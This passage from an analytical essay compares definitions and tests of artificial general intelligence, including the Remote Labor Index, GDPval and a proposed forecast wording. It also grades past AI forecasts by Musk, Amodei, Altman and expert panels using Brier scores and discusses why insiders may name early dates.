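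Even a clean result from the Einstein test would be hard to interpret. The model that took the test would not be the one on sale, so the test would evaluate a training method rather than a product such as Astra. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns of both false positives and false negatives in intelligence testing, and the Einstein test would produce false negatives for almost all humans. It could be a fascinating experiment on scientific creativity, but it is a poor threshold for *human-level* performance.

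The alternative is to wait for a model to produce a theory that is new today, but then nobody knows the answer in advance, and confirming it could take years of experiments. Mathematics avoids that delay because experts can check a proof directly. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpoge, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in collaboration with Claude. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk said superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that machines still can't drive everywhere a person can, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice.

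If the proof holds up, it is an extraordinary result. It still wouldn't pass Hassabis's test, because Riemann posed the question in 1859 and a human mathematician worked on the answer with the model. The proof does make it harder to argue that current systems can't contribute anything original. No mathematical proof could answer LeCun's objection, which is about breadth.

### Tests of paid work

AI could do work that customers would pay for without matching the greatest scientists. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's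 and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

Manus, the best agent at launch, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Many of the failures were mundane, such as corrupted files, missing parts or a video much shorter than the client had ordered. These results are from late 2025, almost a year before Astra, so they can't settle a claim about current models.

OpenAI's test, GDPval, produced very different results that same autumn. It covers 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the expert or better on just under half the tasks. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting about 71 percent for GPT-5.2. The tasks are real, but most involve producing self-contained documents, spreadsheets or presentations. Many of the freelance projects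 are longer and need several kinds of file to work together. In late 2025, a journalist could therefore have cited a serious test to claim either that AI was nearly level with professionals at paid work or that it failed at almost all of it.

Newer models don't improve at everything at once. Astra had just beaten people at unfamiliar games, but according to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it scored around 80 Elo points lower than its predecessor on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value. The firm also found a gain of about the same size on long knowledge-work tasks. On the usual Elo scale, which is also used in chess, an 80-point gap means that the stronger side wins about 61 percent of the time, so both changes were slight.

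### Three verdicts on the same systems

| Definition or test | Tasks | People to match | Physical work | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Not excluded | None named |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | A wide range | Median skilled adult | Excluded | None named |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Adapted intelligence tests | Well-educated adult | Excluded | Anyone |
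| AGI as ARC Prize defines it | Any skill a human can acquire | "A human" | Not excluded | None for the definition |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | All human abilities | Einstein and elite athletes | Included | None named |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | The freelancer who did the job | Excluded | Trained evaluators |

None of these sets a limit on cost, and none of the five definitions says how often the machine may fail.

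Astra and Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, both easily qualify as Emerging AGI, as did the ChatGPT of 2023. Whether they qualify as Competent depends on the choice of tasks. The consultancy Forrester takes a generous view in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and thinks independent experts keep raising the standard for AGI.

Astra almost certainly does not meet the ten-ability definition. It would probably do far better than GPT-5 at reasoning, given its results on ARC-AGI-3. But the definition also requires full marks for storing long-term memories. Keeping notes during a game falls far short of learning on the job, which Hassabis still listed as unsolved in 2026. A system with no points for storage and full marks for everything else would score 90 percent.

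Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the answer is a less certain no. On OpenAI's own figures, collected by AGI Society, Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but neither score translates into a share of economically valuable work. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, judged Fable 5.2 by a narrower definition, which requires a model to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. That leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. He was very impressed by the model, which, among other things, read public agendas from 201 local governments to start a small business for him. But his verdict in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is "almost", because it still falls well behind people in important parts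 of many tasks. A model that falls short of this narrower definition is unlikely to outperform people at most of the work in the whole economy, although the charter compares AI with "humans", which may be an easier standard than Mollick's comparison with experts.

Depending on the definition, the same test results can therefore mean that the systems are AGI, probably not AGI yet, or almost certainly not AGI. Even one person can hold several standards. Gary Marcus is among the 33 people who signed the ten-ability definition, and he also accepts Hassabis's much harder one. With Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, he proposed a list of ten tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of the ten look more like superintelligence. When Huang declared AGI in September, Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence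 and no definitions". That was fair, but Marcus's own answer would also depend on which of the three definitions he used.

### A wording for both sides

Two people who disagree about AGI can still agree on a test result to forecast, provided neither has to call it AGI. Suppose an optimist expects human-level systems by the end of 2029 and a sceptic doesn't. The optimist will reject a test that includes roofing or a new theory of physics, and the sceptic will reject one that consists of exam questions or lets strong coding results hide failures elsewhere. Both should be able to accept blind comparisons of AI and human work on unpublished paid tasks, with a minimum score in every occupation tested.

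The sceptic will also want evidence that the system can learn on the job. The test can include several projects in a row from the same client, who corrects the early ones and expects the later ones to reflect those corrections. The optimist can then use any harness that is part of the product on sale.

The minimum for each occupation has to allow for chance. With 100 comparisons in each of 20 occupations, a system exactly as good as the professionals would win about 50 in each, but it would almost always win fewer than 50 in at least one occupation by chance. It would win fewer than 35 in at least one only about 2 percent of the time. At the Remote Labor Index's average price, hiring professionals for all 2,000 projects would cost about $1.3 million, a small fraction of what companies spend on training a leading model.

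The forecast could then read:

1. **Event.** By 31 December 2029 a company will have on public sale a single AI system that passes the test below. The optimist chooses which system to enter. The seller may include any tools and memory, but must use the same version and settings throughout, and no person may help with the work.
2. **Tasks.** The evaluator draws 20 occupations at random from an official list of those that people do mainly on a computer. In each, ten clients supply ten unpublished projects apiece. Clients comment on every result, and at least half of their later projects depend on earlier comments.
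3. **Comparison.** A professional with at least five years' experience does the same projects and gets the same kind of comments. The client sees both results without knowing who produced them and picks the better one. A tie gives each side half a point.
4. **Pass mark.** The system scores at least 1,000 points out of 2,000 and at least 35 out of 100 in every occupation. Running it costs no more in total than the professionals' fees.
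5. **Judge.** Both sides name the evaluator and pay for the test when they sign. The evaluator publishes the result by 31 December 2030. Each side appoints one arbitrator, those two appoint a third, and a majority of the three settles any dispute.
6. **No test.** If the evaluator can't complete the test, the forecast is void and counts for neither side.
7. **Probabilities.** The optimist says 60 percent and the sceptic 5 percent.

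If the system passes, the optimist's Brier score is 0.16 and the sceptic's is 0.90. If it fails, the optimist scores 0.36 and the sceptic 0.0025.

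## How earlier forecasts turned out, and whether insiders know more

No company leader has made a forecast on terms as detailed as those, but the dates for four of their well-known forecasts have passed, as have those for a number of expert forecasts. The leaders' broad claims about what AI would do were too early, while the experts' forecasts of test scores were mostly too late. Both records are short, and mistakes get more attention than successes.

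### Musk's deadline of 2025

In the summer of 2020, Elon Musk told the New York Times that working with AI at Tesla made him confident that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He added that this didn't mean everything would go to hell by then, only that things would get "unstable or weird". The Irish Times' *Elon Musk* reprints the interview. The Independent reported his forecast at the time as a claim that AI could overtake humans by 2025.

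Musk gave nearly the same deadline again in April 2024. In an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist "probably around the end of next year". He had previously expected "full" AGI in 2029, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024).

Both forecasts failed on any ordinary reading of "smarter". In late 2025 the best agent in the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Language models already had more factual knowledge than any one person in April 2024, so if "smarter" meant that, Musk was describing the present rather than making a forecast.

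His longer-range forecast has also slipped. In the 2024 interview he expected AI to be smarter than every human on earth within five years, or by 2029. In July 2026 he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). If he meant the same event both times, the date moved back by 27 months, which is the time that had passed between the two forecasts.

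### Amodei's 90 percent

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), doesn't make clear whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he meant Anthropic's, but he was answering a question about jobs in general.

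If he meant all code everywhere, the forecast had clearly failed by September 2025. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be more than double these estimates for the forecast to be right.

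The narrower reading is closer to being correct. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* a little over seven months after the forecast. Redwood thought AI was writing about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code, though around 90 percent on a minority of teams. Counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts that staff run once, would bring the share closer to 90 percent. Redwood drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check these figures.

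Amodei said in September that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. A few weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood is more troubled by the "absolutely true" claim than by the forecast, because Amodei never clearly withdrew the claim and journalists repeated it.

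Even if the forecast had been correct, the gain in productivity might have been smaller than it suggests. Redwood guesses that engineers whose tools write 90 percent of their code become less than twice as productive. METR (2026) suggests that the amount of code can grow faster than the amount of useful work, because AI may need more than twice as much code as a person to do the same thing, and because some of the new code may not have been worth writing by hand.

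### Altman's "may"

Sam Altman's forecast was more cautious. Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections*, a January blog post, that OpenAI believed the first AI agents "may" start working alongside employees that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. Read literally, the forecast could hardly turn out wrong, because "may" allows for either outcome.

Most people took it as a prediction. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, encouraged that reading by saying that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started doing things in the real world, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, treats the prediction as a failure. He is right about companies in general, since agents could finish few ordinary freelance jobs that autumn.

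But Altman wrote "the first" agents, and programming is a plausible first case. Redwood Research cites Anthropic employees who said in 2025 that Claude was speeding them up by 20 to 40 percent. If they were right, agents had materially changed the output of at least one company, although that company makes them. Altman's forecast was therefore arguably right as he worded it, although what the press took it to mean did not happen.

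### Experts on benchmarks

The experts on the LEAP panel have made the opposite mistake. In a survey between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

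A reader commented that the problem set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total. If the 15 are a random sample of such problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent. Even the bottom of that range is above the experts' figure for 2026, though they may have been wrong by much less than the headline suggests.

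In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest task that a model would complete 80 percent of the time on METR's tests by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours. The median expert forecast can be right only if the record hardly rises in the almost eight months from then until the question closes on 31 December.

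They probably arrived at 3.4 hours by using METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, which turns 1.5 hours into 3.4 in just over eight months. At the more recent rate of one doubling every four months, they would have forecast more than six hours. Ajeya Cotra made the same mistake in January, and so did Redwood in autumn 2025, when it argued that Anthropic's date for powerful AI was much too early. Redwood extrapolated METR's trend to 16 hours at 50 percent success and three hours at 80 percent by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached both in March. Redwood may still be right about powerful AI, which it gave about a 6 percent chance of arriving by early 2027.

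The most systematic evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the institute held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what had happened by 2025. These are the probabilities they had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
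| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four, although their overall accuracy was about the same.

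These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines did. So a general habit of underrating new technology can't explain their mistakes about AI.

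Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than extending the trend. This supports using measured trends to forecast benchmark scores, but it is less relevant to AGI because there is no agreed series of AGI scores to extend.

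The institute found that the forecasters with the best and worst short-term accuracy held similar views on the chance of catastrophe by 2100. On one of the tournament's remaining questions, the experts gave a 9 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1 percent.

### The missing probability

The tournament's forecasts can be scored because they came with probabilities. Brier scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. For the mathematics medal, the experts' forecast of 8.6 percent gets a score of (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3 percent gets 0.95. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

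Amodei gave no probability for his claim about code. Redwood assumes that his median was four and a half months, the midpoint of "three to six months", which would mean he thought it about 65 percent likely that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months. He could just as well have meant that this was barely more likely than not, or nearly certain. The table shows how each of these forecasts would score, alongside a hypothetical sceptic's forecast of 20 percent.

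| Probability of 90 percent within six months | Score if the forecast failed | Score if it came true |
|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 65 percent | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 95 percent | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 20 percent (sceptic) | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the forecast is judged by merged code at Anthropic, it failed, and Amodei's score ranges from 0.26, about as good as tossing a coin, to 0.90, which is very poor, depending on how confident he was. If every useful script counts, the forecast may have come true, and greater confidence would improve his score. A critic and an admirer could both assume he was 95 percent confident and still reach opposite conclusions by counting different code, and nothing Amodei said that evening shows which of them is wrong.

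Amodei's critics have the same difficulty. Redwood says it expected his forecast to fail, but it can only guess how it would have scored if it had written down a full forecast. It guesses that it would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, which means giving slightly more than twice as high a probability to what happened. If Amodei gave failure 35 percent, Redwood would have needed to give it slightly more than 70.

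A bold claim is easier to grade when it includes a number. *2025 in AI predictions*, a graded collection, includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 0.6 probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the hardest in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. Although his forecast sounds far wilder, that is much better than the superforecasters' 0.95 for the mathematics medal, because he allowed a 40% chance of being wrong. It would take many more forecasts from both to show who is the better forecaster.

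Amodei did give a probability for a larger forecast that same evening. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that in two, three or perhaps four years there would be models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work. Taking the midpoint of 75 percent, his Brier score would be 0.06 if that happens by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't, assuming it is possible to judge whether it has happened.

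### Would a complete record look the same?

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses, including Musk's 2024 forecast and the forecasts by Amodei and Altman. The site says it logs the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be extreme, so its list would show mostly misses even if company leaders' ordinary forecasts were good.

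The verdicts are debatable too. The Ledger marks Altman's sentence as a plain miss, despite the word "may". The fourth miss is a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger grades it by the number of American radiologists, which rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show how well the software reads scans, because employment depends on whether hospitals adopt it.

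The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades all of them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That makes 48 percent fully right, compared with 20 percent in the Ledger. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the report's authors choose their own questions and grade their own predictions, but the gap gives some idea of how much a success rate can depend on which predictions are included.

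At least one insider forecast, OpenAI's target of a "research intern" by September 2026, has arguably come true, although only OpenAI has judged whether it did. A tally that counts Altman's forecast about agents as a miss should also include this target.

A clear exception on the experts' side is a survey about AI in 2025, which 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too high on how much the public would care about AI, and too low on the companies' revenue by a factor of about two. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

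These respondents differed from LEAP's panel. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people with fairly short timelines, whom AI Digest found largely through its newsletter and social media. People who already expected fast progress may simply have been closer to the truth about benchmarks in 2025, but that doesn't mean they will be closer about AGI. That same year, Gary Marcus, who expects no AGI this decade, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had set with Miles Brundage.

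The pattern still holds after these checks, but only as a tendency. The evidence about company leaders is four statements by three men. Those statements are famous partly because they were so bold, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The evidence about experts is better because the institute scored every tournament question that had come due, including those where the forecasters did well.

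Experts could underestimate progress on benchmarks while executives overestimate it elsewhere. A benchmark measures one kind of task, with a clear score that developers can work to raise. To be smarter than any human, or to join the workforce, AI needs many abilities at once, so the date depends on whichever ability develops slowest. If one group's forecast is wrong, that is therefore only weak evidence for the other group's AGI date.

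### How far ahead insiders can see

The people who run AI companies have information that others lack. They use models before release, read research that their companies never publish and decide how much to spend on the next model. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. During those months, forecasters at Anthropic had access to a model that almost nobody else had seen.

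He also described an older and more impressive case. In 2019 and 2020, he and colleagues at OpenAI noticed that models costing $1,000 to $10,000 to train improved steadily with more computing power and data. They forecast that this would continue even when training cost billions of dollars, and that within five years models would earn billions and help people write code. Most of that has happened. He gave this account long afterwards, and other people's failed forecasts from the same period have mostly been forgotten. But his group did leave to found a company based on this forecast.

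In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he might not have foreseen how strongly it would favour code. That is a good record for predicting a trend over many years. But Hassabis's October forecast gave two possible waits, and a two-year error would be as long as the shorter one.

Musk's 2020 forecast was wrong even though he based it on what he had seen at Tesla. Amodei's forecast about code is a fairer test, because it should have been about as easy as an insider's forecast can be. On the narrow reading, it concerned his own company and product, looked only months ahead, and predicted something his staff could count. In October 2025, Redwood thought that reaching 90 percent would take nine to fifteen months from the date of the forecast, two to three times as long as the four-and-a-half-month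 midpoint of Amodei's range.

If Hassabis's estimate of two to three years were too short by the same proportion, AGI would arrive between late 2030 and 2036, which is still earlier than most of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey expect. This shows how much even a moderate error could matter, but one case isn't enough to work out how much to adjust other forecasts.

There is little direct evidence of how far ahead insiders can see. Unreleased models probably give them a lead of some months, as the first Claude did. Spending plans reach further, perhaps a few years, since companies have to order chips and build data centres well before they use them. Amodei said in 2025 that spending on models was growing about tenfold a year. But a budget shows only how big the next model will be, so insiders still have to estimate its abilities from past trends. Amodei acknowledged this limit too, saying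 of his own models, "You don't truly know what they're capable of" until a million people are using them.

Insiders have even less of an advantage in predicting when AI will gain the abilities that Hassabis lists as missing, such as continual learning. If a laboratory has a promising unpublished result, its leaders have reason to forecast an earlier date. Otherwise they are guessing when somebody will have an idea, just as outsiders are. Outsiders can't tell which is the case, so an insider's shorter forecast deserves some attention but is hard to weigh.

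### Reasons to name an early date

Company leaders also benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Morris notes that when Musk made his 2024 forecast, he was trying to persuade investors to put billions of dollars into xAI at a valuation of $18 billion. An early date supports a higher price before a share sale. It also helps with recruitment, since engineers would rather join a company that is about to build AGI than one that might do so in 2050.

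Leaders can have motives other than money for making AGI sound close. Hassabis admits that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and others pay attention, though he has not said that he changed his dates for that purpose. Still, someone who believes that governments are dangerously unprepared has a sincere reason to mention the early end of a range and leave out the late one. To work out his best estimate, listeners would need to know how much of the urgency is meant to influence them.

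Showing that someone has a motive doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, and some motives favour caution. Amodei said that if progress stopped, people would "spend the next ten years laughing at me". Redwood points out that Anthropic's approach to safety depends on the public trusting what it says about its models, which gives the company a reason to be careful. The trouble is timing. A company benefits from an exciting forecast straight away, in its next round of fundraising, and pays for a failed one years later, if at all. Musk's case suggests that the cost can be low. Morris lists his missed dates for self-driving cars, a flight to Mars and Tesla's Cybertruck, and investors have continued to back him. (That list also suggests that some of his optimism is temperament, since it isn't confined to AI.)

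How companies spend their money is better evidence of what their leaders believe. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic doesn't buy more computing power if AGI is so near. A company that was sure AGI would arrive in two years would want all the chips it could get. One that put the chance at 75 percent might hold back, because buying for a boom that came two years late could ruin it. Large but limited spending is therefore consistent with a sincere forecast that allows for some doubt, but it fits badly with a date that a leader presents as nearly certain.

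### People who already expect AGI soon

People at companies trying to build AGI would probably give early dates even if they had no special knowledge and no motive to exaggerate, because someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away is less likely to found or join such a company. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since many of them are there because they already expected AGI soon.

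If this is so, surveys should find that company staff expect AGI earlier than outsiders do, but the available data are too limited to show whether they do. LEAP found no systematic difference between industry staff and economists, but both LEAP and AI Impacts reach few people at the leading companies. Redwood cautions that most of Anthropic's employees may not share the company's official forecast for powerful AI. A public survey that asked the same question of staff at several laboratories and similar researchers elsewhere would help a great deal. But even a clear difference wouldn't show whether staff knew more or had joined because they already expected AGI early.

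Leaders in AI safety make a useful comparison, because many of them want AI companies to slow down. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting, forecast when AGI would arrive and agreed to share their answers publicly. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopt it. The median respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. Half of the respondents put that 50 percent date between 2031 and 2036, and 22 percent saw at least an even chance of AGI by 2030.

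This is close to AI Impacts' question about the full automation of labor, for which the 50 percent year was 2098, or 65 years later. Some of that gap comes from the threshold, since the last tenth of jobs may be by far the hardest to automate, and some from timing, since the summit's attendees answered 14 months later. The largest cause is probably how the attendees were selected. The organisers invited people who already worked on AGI risks. People who worry most about AGI tend to expect it soon, and most of those who expect it in 2100 work on something else. One critic in the discussion that followed thought the guests represented only about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

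Several respondents said that their dates were later because of robots, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The group's date for the kind of AGI that most company leaders describe might therefore be around 2031, only about two years after the end of Hassabis's October range. The people in this group have no products that an early date would help sell, but it does help their cause. Like company staff, they also chose their work partly because of what they believed about AI.

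The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. These respondents may be less neutral than they seem, because people who agree to answer a long survey about AI and security are probably more impressed by AI than their colleagues are. Few of them can have tested unreleased models themselves, so their expectations may come largely from what the companies have told them.
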